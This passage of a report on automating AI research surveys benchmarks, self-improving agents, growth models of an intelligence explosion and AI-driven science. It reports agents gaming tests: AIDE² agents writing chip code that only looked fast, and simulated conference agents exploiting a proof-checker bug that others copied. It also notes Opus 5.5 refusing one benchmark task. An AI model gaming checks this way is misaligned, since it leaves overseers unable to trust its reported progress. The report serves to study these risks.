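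Together, the two sets give a rough idea of how Claude would compare with a researcher over a whole investigation. If four in five of the researcher's moves were strong, a model with these win rates would beat the researcher on about 29% of all moves. It would win half only if about two-thirds of the researcher's moves were weak. This comparison slightly understates Claude's ability, since suggesting the same strong move as the researcher doesn't count as a win.

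Another problem is that the judge's information favored Claude's suggestions over the researcher's detours. The judge had evidence that the detour had gone wrong, but none about where Claude's suggestion would have led, because nobody had tried it. For the strong moves, the bias runs the other way, since the judge had evidence that the researcher's choice worked. The check on the 127 strong moves therefore rules out a judge that always prefers Claude's answers, but not one that relies mostly on how things turned out.

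Hindsight can't easily explain the improvement from 51% to 64%, because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller than 13 points. Newer models may also write suggestions that another Claude finds more persuasive.

### Choosing experiments

A better test would carry out the steps that AI suggests and measure what they achieve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this by dividing research between two roles. The model being tested is the Researcher, which describes experiments and interprets the results. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the programs, so a model can't do well merely by being a better programmer. Human experts worked through the same Coder, which was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

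The benchmark has eight tasks, ranging from selecting training data to protecting models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one task that they left out of the benchmark. In that task, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (fragments of text) from unfiltered web pages in nine languages and must select 500 million for training a small model. The score counts every language equally, but there are 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages, how strictly to filter out junk, and which of these questions to test first. Each trial uses some of its 40 hours on a single chip.

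Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the subject first, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

The main measure is how much compute a model needs to match that standard. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours on the chip and the model reaches it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The interval is wide because results on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. Even so, this is the best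 evidence that AI can now choose experiments as well as experts when the problem and the score are clear.

The trend is harder to interpret, because AI is improving quickly at reaching good results early but much more slowly at reaching better ones. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores, relative to the expert's, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two rates can differ because progress slows down within a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, and a model is always 0.1 ahead. The model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so it is twice as efficient, but its score after 40 hours is only 10% higher than the expert's.

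None of the models invented a new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 classify 540 final submissions, and all of them tuned, combined or modified known methods. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs found no inventions. The experts' submissions contained none either. Of those, 20% tuned known methods, 72% combined them and 8% modified them. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough to make invention worth the risk, so the benchmark can't show whether AI could invent a method when a problem required it.

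The experts were still better at knowing which results to trust. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it was more likely to mistake a chance improvement for a real one.

LeCun's objection that language models are bad at predicting what an experiment will reveal can also be tested. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the score will be the same as last time) and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the present trend, models would close 90% of the gap in late 2030. Their predictions are mediocre and improving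 slowly, but they still match experts at choosing experiments, perhaps because running an experiment that takes few resources can make up for a poor prediction.

All of this depends on having a clear score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the data for checking progress, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison favors the experts, who could see their scores. The models built their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data that might resemble the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, which was often a poor guide.

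### An agent that improves the researcher

In these experiments, the agents' own software stayed the same. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI in which one agent rewrites another agent's software to make it better at research. The system has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a program, such as one that trains a model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the research agent's code and past grades and proposes a rewrite. The new version attempts all the tasks and replaces the old one only if it scores higher on average on data it could not see.

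AIDE² rewrites only the software around its language models, not the models themselves. That software controls what the agent remembers, which attempt it builds on and when it gives up on an approach.

In one eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A commercial agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two repeat runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

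Some of the changes concerned research strategy. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent keeps several approaches going, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites, and every five steps it applies a different approach to its best solution. It also reads a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts. Weco AI replayed the agent's runs and found that one accepted change, a rule for avoiding lucky scores, had never altered a choice.

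The improvements carried over to new tasks. On four benchmarks not used to select it, the final agent matched or beat the human-built agent, including on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. It also cheated less. In a test of code for AI chips, the share of cases in which an agent's code looked fast in isolation but didn't bring a matching gain in real training fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

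This process is recursive only if the improved agent is also better at making improvements. Weco AI tested this by putting a version from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with the human-built agent in the same role. Over three runs each, their average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40, but three runs are too few to establish that this difference is real.

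Both averages are also very close to the 0.778 that the original run reached. Scores may have plateaued, perhaps because better software can get only so much out of a fixed model, and the tasks may have left little room for improvement. AIDE² has shown that an agent can improve a research agent, but not that one round of improvement makes the next easier.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, takes the complementary approach of training the model inside the agent. The team assembled 5,758 machine learning tasks that software can score and trained a model with 35 billion weights to write, improve, debug and combine programs, rewarding it according to how well the programs ran. The agent searches for solutions using the same four operations. With the search software unchanged, training raised the model's average medal rate on a set of data science contests from 39%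 to 61%. An enhanced version of the search raised it further, to 71%.

The skill also carried over to a separate benchmark of scientific problems, where the trained model matched the best known result on 70% of tasks, compared with 50% for the untrained one. A system could in principle combine this training with AIDE² and improve both its model and its software. But *Frontis-MA1* does not claim full recursive self-improvement. People designed the training process and would have to start the next round.

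### Research without a score

In nearly all of these experiments, someone had already chosen a problem and a numerical measure of success. Two recent benchmarks test whether AI can judge what is worth working on.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. No score exists for such a question, so the study used the opinions of experienced researchers as the standard. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, which is barely distinguishable from chance given a margin of error of about ten points. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 performed near chance, although it had roughly matched the experts on the four TasteVal tasks when it could see its score.

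However, that 77% is for the easiest cases. When researchers first rated the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose after they discussed their differences in pairs, and Baig and colleagues then kept only confident ratings and pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. Some disagreements came from misreadings, but others were about whether a technique would work. Models do worse than experts on the clear cases, and there may be no reliable human judgement for them to match on the rest.

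*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead judged AI proposals by what researchers did next. It gave six models the research literature as of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The models matched people fairly well on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison is useful evidence about whether AI can keep up with a field, but it counts a better idea that nobody pursued as a failure and rewards the crowding around popular topics that Narayanan and Kapoor think already holds research back.

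Neither benchmark requires AI to choose a whole research programme. A laboratory might have to decide whether to devote most of next year's compute to a new network design, better reinforcement learning or alignment. No score can settle that in advance. The results may take a year and look bad for the first six months, and nobody finds out what the rejected options would have achieved. People rely on long experience to make such choices, but automated systems may not build up that experience. Chen and colleagues describe "scientific amnesia", in which these systems get better results from one project to the next without accumulating any knowledge of how to do research.

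Wen and colleagues suggest that AI may not need taste if only results count, because trying a wide range of ideas may work just as well as knowing which are good. Their experiment supports this for short trials, as each training run took less than two hours. But trying many ideas becomes a weaker substitute for judgement as the final test gets more expensive. A company can't try 150 ways of training a frontier model, so it has to run small trials and guess which results will hold at full scale. The method that failed to help Claude Sonnet 4 had looked excellent in small trials.

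A direct test would give AI systems and experienced research leaders the same amount of compute, let each side choose its projects for six months or a year, and then measure how much the resulting methods improved a new model. It would need several teams on each side, because one lucky project could otherwise decide the outcome. The test would be expensive, but it would be much closer to the choices people still make at Anthropic and OpenAI.

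A company might be able to let AI build its successors without people even if AI could not pass such a test. People could set one goal, such as reaching a given level of capability with less compute, and leave AI to pursue it for generation after generation. Most of the decisions would be of a kind that AI already makes well, where there is a clear score and AI can run many small trials. But no one would be checking whether the goal was still the right one.

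## How fast progress would run without people

If AI could pursue a single goal across many generations of models, a company could let it work without waiting for people. The time saved would depend on how much people now slow the development process. Progress would then keep getting faster only if each new model sped up research by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining research slowed it down.

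### The last tenth of the work

Slow code review limits the benefit of fast coding, and Amdahl's law gives the general rule. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a new model takes 100 days to develop and AI does 90% of the work 50 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 1.8, but people still need ten days for the rest, so the whole job takes 11.8 days, about 8.5 times faster than before. If AI also does the last tenth at the same speed, the job takes two days, 50 times faster than before. Automating that last tenth makes development almost six times as fast again, which is why the word "full" matters. Even with 99% of the work automated, development would be only about 34 times faster.

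This calculation leaves out the time that chips need to do their work. If 20 of the 100 days were training runs that better research couldn't shorten, removing every person would make the process only 4.6 times faster. The calculation also gives a one-off gain, whereas a closed loop would keep producing better researchers.

### When each model speeds up the next

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, illustrated this feedback with one AI worker that writes three research papers in three months. Its findings double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two workers. The next doubling is harder and takes four papers, but two workers finish those in two months, so progress speeds up. If that doubling took eight papers instead, the two workers would need four months, and progress would slow down. Progress holds steady when each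 doubling takes exactly twice the effort of the one before.

Economists express the same idea in a growth model. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much work a fixed set of chips can do. Software then grows at the rate

*g* = θ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *R* is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is normally no higher than 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

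While people do the research, *R* grows mainly when a company hires. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling software efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if this ratio is above 1, slows if it is below 1 and stays constant if it is exactly 1.

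In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With β at 1 and λ at 1.2, each takes 0.87 of the time of the one before. With λ at 0.7, each takes 1.23 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the two cases soon diverge:

| | Accelerating (λ = 1.2) | Fading (λ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 28 months |
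| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 30 years |

The λ of 1.2 is only for illustration, since a λ above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they duplicate work. A λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 also give returns of 1.2, but each doubling then takes only 7% less time than the one before. Progress speeds up when the ratio λ/β is above 1, by an amount that depends on the difference λ − β.

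A fading loop can still be fast for a while, because replacing people may speed up progress a lot at the start. If that jump is eightfold, the first doubling in the fading case takes six weeks instead of a year, and software doubles five times in the first twelve months. The pace falls back to its old level after ten doublings, which take nearly four years.

### How much progress fits in before the limits

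In the accelerating example, the doubling times never add up to more than 7.7 years, however many doublings there are. The model therefore predicts infinitely good software before the end of the eighth year. By the time software was a trillion times as efficient, the next doubling would take only a day and a half. Software can't literally become infinitely good, because answering even a simple question takes some computation, and so does training a successor. The exponents also come from a period of much slower growth and may not hold when growth is so much faster. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that frictions in natural systems usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, which produces an S-shaped curve.

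Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much progress could happen first. They start from AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the process to check it. Three uncertain numbers then drive the result:

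- Software progress initially becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research start somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the returns fall with each doubling and reach zero at the limit. They estimate about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They think 30 years of progress in one would require a radically different kind of AI. Growth in compute has supplied about half of recent progress, so with compute fixed, three years of overall progress would require six years' worth of software improvements.

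Davidson and Houlden call this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", and their estimate of the distance to the limits is partly guesswork. Still, it shows that there is a middle ground between no acceleration and an overnight explosion. Most of their range falls there, at speeds that would be extraordinary but would still leave months between major advances.

One objection is that training each successor takes months, however quickly AI finds new ideas. In the 2023 talk, Davidson replied that a company could use some of its software gains to shorten training. After a 10,000-fold improvement, it could train for one month instead of three and still get the equivalent of a 3,333-fold improvement. This works well when the gains are that large, but if software has improved only twofold since the last run, cutting training to a third would more than cancel the gain. Some improvements, such as better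 tools around the model, need no new training run, but they don't produce a successor.

### What past research suggests about the returns

AI does not yet do all the research anywhere, so estimates of the returns to research effort come from years when people did it. Researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In the newest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that software has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of those growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07. Each doubling of total research effort would then make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

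Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in March 2025, had argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Epoch AI has published estimates for language models and computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues have studied computer chess. Tadepalli compares them:

| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several areas of software | None | 1–4 |
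| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are slightly above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. Chess programs and image classifiers may be poor guides to frontier models. Tadepalli's main source is more relevant because it tracks how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on difficult science questions has fallen. But it covers few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training. The resulting range is about 1.5 to 7.5 times a year, and this uncertainty matters more than any other in the calculation.

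Tadepalli also challenges the assumption that many weak researchers can replace one excellent researcher. If that were always true, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore says two things must grow fast enough: the amount of work each chip does on tasks AI can already handle, and the share of research tasks AI can handle.

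Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its tests to estimate how AI's share of the work would grow. Each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people did 10% of the work, their share would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two. By Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 to 25 and then to about 62. A process could therefore keep accelerating without becoming fully autonomous, as long as the human share kept shrinking fast enough.

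On Tadepalli's figures, it probably would, because the capability returns are 3.45, although the range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values at which it would not. But this assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Choosing a research direction may take an experienced person an hour and still be beyond a model that can program for a week, so the human share of the work could stop shrinking long before AI's time horizon stops growing.

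When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different inputs, progress kept accelerating in 49% of runs. This isn't a 49% probability, because the inputs only span the published evidence and the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. The result depended heavily on one input, the rate of efficiency growth. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the runs with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth, but in none of those with the slowest fifth.

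### Is the loop already strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates a threshold for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, one that could apply before AI does all the research. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

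The threshold follows from two estimates. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software has the same effect. They also estimate the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. With returns of 1, the threshold is reached when those 6.5 points raise research productivity by the same factor of about 2.7, or roughly 15% a point.

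They put the actual gain at about 9% a point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from AI in the spring. To meet the threshold over those 16 points, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold. By October, the gain was about twelvefold in informal polls at Anthropic, but newer models had also added points to the index, so the polls don't show that the company had crossed the threshold.

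The gap between 9% and the 15% threshold offers limited reassurance because the threshold depends on uncertain growth rates. One estimate from Epoch AI is that software efficiency has been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. In the same formula, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the rough 9% would already exceed. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation can't establish whether the companies are above or below the threshold, but it does show which figures they would need to publish.

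Even if the loop starts to accelerate, it may do so only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training much faster than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose a training run costs $100 million, split equally between two processes, and AI makes only one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls to $50.5 million, and further improvements to that process can save at most another $0.5 million. Progress then slows until AI can also improve the other process.

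### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

The main objection to a fast closed loop is that research also needs compute for experiments. If AI researchers can get by with fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better, labour and compute are what economists call substitutes. If every idea needs a large test run, they are complements, and a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

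Economists measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and the condition for acceleration is the one in the growth model. When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Growth can keep accelerating in that case only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. That seems unlikely, because if it were true, human researchers alone could have produced the same explosion.

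Between these cases, at σ = 1, extra labour always helps but with diminishing effect. Cotra's square-root rule and Davidson and Houlden's simulations both assume this. It matters for the estimates of returns because AI companies were adding chips for experiments at roughly the same rate as staff. If labour and compute contributed equally, half of the research effort would stop growing once compute was fixed. Tadepalli's 1.07 would fall to about 0.5, and the loop would fade. Davidson and Houlden lower their returns to account for scarce compute, but they also raise them to account for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

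*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses company spending to estimate σ. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee. The paper's estimate, based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, is 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

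They then measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, and estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because computing became much cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew even faster than its price fell, so a full-size experiment became more expensive.

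Neither estimate deserves much weight. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. More seriously, Whitfill and Wu had a figure for OpenAI's split between research and training compute for only one year, and they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, whose effect the second estimate is meant to measure.

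Even the figure for that one year is in doubt. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That makes the ratio of research to training compute 27 times as high as the one Whitfill and Wu used. The two estimates may define these categories differently, but a gap that large shows that outsiders know little about how AI companies use their chips.

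Research effort can have a high limit even if labour and compute are complements. Suppose they have equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's formula and AI supplies unlimited labour. Research effort can then at most double if σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5, but it can rise 16-fold if σ is 0.8. Labour and compute are complements at both values, so a loop could stop accelerating and still run far faster than people ever had.

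### Cheaper experiments and more chips

Davidson called the need for experiments the strongest objection but thought abundant AI labour might get round it. Some improvements don't require large experiments. Fine-tuning, or further training to adapt a finished model, often takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and better prompts or tools may take none.

Researchers can also test an idea on a small model and predict how it will work on a large one. If trials at a thousandth of full size were reliable, the same chips could test a thousand times as many ideas. But people already do this, and Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small trials.

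There is some evidence that AI models are becoming more efficient with experimental compute, since the best models in the TasteVal benchmark have improved rapidly on this measure. But those experiments were small, and small trials save little compute if their results often fail at full scale, as the weak-to-strong method did on Claude Sonnet 4.

Some methods may work only at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that better pretraining methods improved efficiency about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold at the frontier. In an extreme case, each new method would help only in a larger training run than the previous method needed. A closed loop with fixed hardware would then soon run out of useful discoveries, even if its researchers had unlimited time and made no mistakes.

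In practice, though, the supply of hardware is growing. Epoch AI estimated earlier in 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3 times a year. Its October estimate for newly sold chips was lower, at 2.5 times a year. This growth makes little difference to a fast loop over a few months, but over several years it could sustain a loop that would otherwise fade.

In the fading example, where λ is 0.7 and β is 1, if a company's compute grew 2.5 times a year, its software growth would eventually settle at about 8.5 times a year, compared with roughly threefold in the past. More chips run more AI researchers, which offsets the growing difficulty of the research. If compute grew 3.3 times a year, software growth would settle at about 16 times. These figures ignore the need for experiments and stretch the model well beyond the data behind it, but they show that returns below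 1 don't imply a stall while companies keep adding chips.

*From AGI to ASI* makes a similar point about ideas getting harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. The paper conservatively estimates that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better software, grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. They would still need to run experiments, though, and chips used to run AI researchers can't be used for experiments at the same time.

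Extra chips need money, power and buildings. Better AI can bring in revenue to pay for them, but this is another, slower feedback loop because construction takes time. Data could also run short. *From AGI to ASI* notes that the supply of good human text is growing more slowly than the models that train on it. AI and simulations can generate more data, but training repeatedly on a model's unfiltered output can make later models worse.

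### A reproduction number for AI research

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, applies similar reasoning to AI research. Its reproduction number compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder the next improvement has become:

reproduction number = closure × gain / hardening

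*Gain* is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. *Closure* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. *Hardening* is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. The reproduction number is gain times closure, divided by hardening. Suppose the gain is 30%, half of it reaches the next system, and further progress gets 10% harder. The reproduction number is then 15/10, or 1.5, and the effects of small improvements grow from one generation to the next. If only a quarter of the gain reaches the next system, the number is 0.75 and the effects fade.

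A laboratory can have high closure in this sense without being a closed loop, if people quickly check and adopt the AI's ideas. It can also run without people and still have low closure, if most of its results fail when it trains a new model. Removing people therefore helps only if they were holding back more good ideas than bad ones.

The model also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. A company that doubles its budget may advance faster without changing its reproduction number. Progress may also look ordinary for a while after a company's reproduction number passes 1, because the extra growth starts out tiny. So we can't tell from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed whether the company's reproduction number is above or below 1.

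The delay between one system and the next limits how fast progress can run. However many researchers and experiments a laboratory has, an improvement can't multiply by more than the reproduction number during that delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small advantage can grow to at most 2.25 times its original size in a year. With a delay of three months, the limit is about five times. Shortening training and testing could therefore matter as much as having better ideas.

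The paper runs several scenarios with a six-month delay and measures the time each takes to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has broadly human-level abilities, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which goes far beyond them. It places AGI halfway to the limit of the current approach to AI, and ASI 80% of the way there.

| Gain from feedback | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
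|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

These dates are not forecasts, because the 24 years come from older expert surveys and the values for gain and hardening were chosen to illustrate different outcomes. They are more useful for showing that feedback shortens the later stage far more than the earlier one, because its effects compound. Even the weakest feedback in the table, which never brings the reproduction number above 1, shortens the gap between AGI and ASI by almost 20 years.

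In every scenario the reproduction number eventually falls below 1, because progress gets harder near the limit. A new idea as important as the Transformer could move that limit and start another burst. Progress might then alternate between rapid and slower periods.

In the model, progress can also become self-amplifying across several laboratories when it would not in any one alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's discoveries. The number for the pair is 1.1. An auditor who measured each company in isolation would find both below the threshold, even though the industry as a whole had passed it. Published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs carry ideas between companies, so secrecy might slow the industry while helping one company keep its lead.

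### What remains open

None of these models shows how AI would come up with the improvements. *From AGI to ASI* treats the outcome as an open question because there is no earlier case to estimate from. Self-improvement could speed up explosively, stall quickly or fall somewhere in between. The paper suggests looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use early rounds of self-improvement to predict where later ones would level off. That would require data from several comparable rounds, with people's contributions measured separately, and no company has published such data.

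One obstacle discussed in the report is that AI trained on human writing may be good at combining human concepts but bad at forming new ones. According to the report, a present-day model trained on the same amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, probably couldn't work out general relativity. If AI needs new concepts like that, it may have to form and test them through physical experiments, which can't run at the speed of software. This would matter more for designing new chips or discovering a fundamentally different approach to AI than for improving today's training methods, where experiments run on computers.

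A more immediate obstacle is telling whether a new model is better. Every estimate of the returns assumes that the loop keeps real improvements and discards false ones. But AI models keep reaching near-top scores on existing tests, and people can't easily write or mark tests for abilities greater than their own. Without a good measure of general ability, successive models may only get better at passing the tests.

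*From AGI to ASI* describes a study in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents heard about the trick and used it too. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

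AI might learn to write better tests and police them, and giving the objecting agents more authority might have contained the problem. Without such safeguards, a closed loop with a similar bug in its tests could record progress it hadn't made and pass the fault on to its successor. If people had to write new tests for every generation to prevent this, the process would again go only as fast as they could work.

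## What the world could gain

Faster AI research would matter to most people only if the resulting models were good at other things too. Anthropic expects systems that can automate AI research to have skills that carry over to the rest of science. It thinks robotics might quickly follow, with robots becoming cheaper and more useful, as AI models have.

It is reasonable to expect that an agent skilled at AI research could also do much of the daily work in other sciences. Chemists, like AI researchers, read papers, write programs, run experiments and work out why a result looks wrong. But many AI experiments run entirely on computers and finish within hours or days, while a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow and a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment prevents heart attacks. An agent can't practise on thousands of experiments if each one takes a year.

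The most ambitious forecast is about medicine. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI could "cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" and greatly speed up economic growth. He has a personal reason for urgency, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The forecast builds on his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which argued that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In that essay, the 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, whereas in the newer forecast they begin at the time of writing.

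### Three results from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with $1 million for the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

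OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how AI agents found the proof. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

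OpenAI's staff posed the question and also guided the agents' work. After hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, they set agents to work on all the open ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they told some groups to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. About 100 agents then settled a similar question about fluids without friction. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the new result. They also used a coding agent to collect each group's best ideas, then passed these on to other groups. One researcher compared this role to that of a bumblebee carrying pollen, as Metz reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

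The proof also relies heavily on earlier work by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the combined flow needed a force too irregular to meet the prize's conditions. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. So AI did the new mathematics, while people directed the research and had earlier supplied a key idea. The result has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't reach infinite speed.

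*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on a wider range of problems. Physicists supplied 50 unpublished problems with known answers, many of them variations on calculations in their own recent papers. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialities would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra worked without hints, using code and web search, and got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. Several of its answers looked wrong until the physicists found errors in their own solutions. It still got 46 right without web search, which suggests it had memorised much of the literature.

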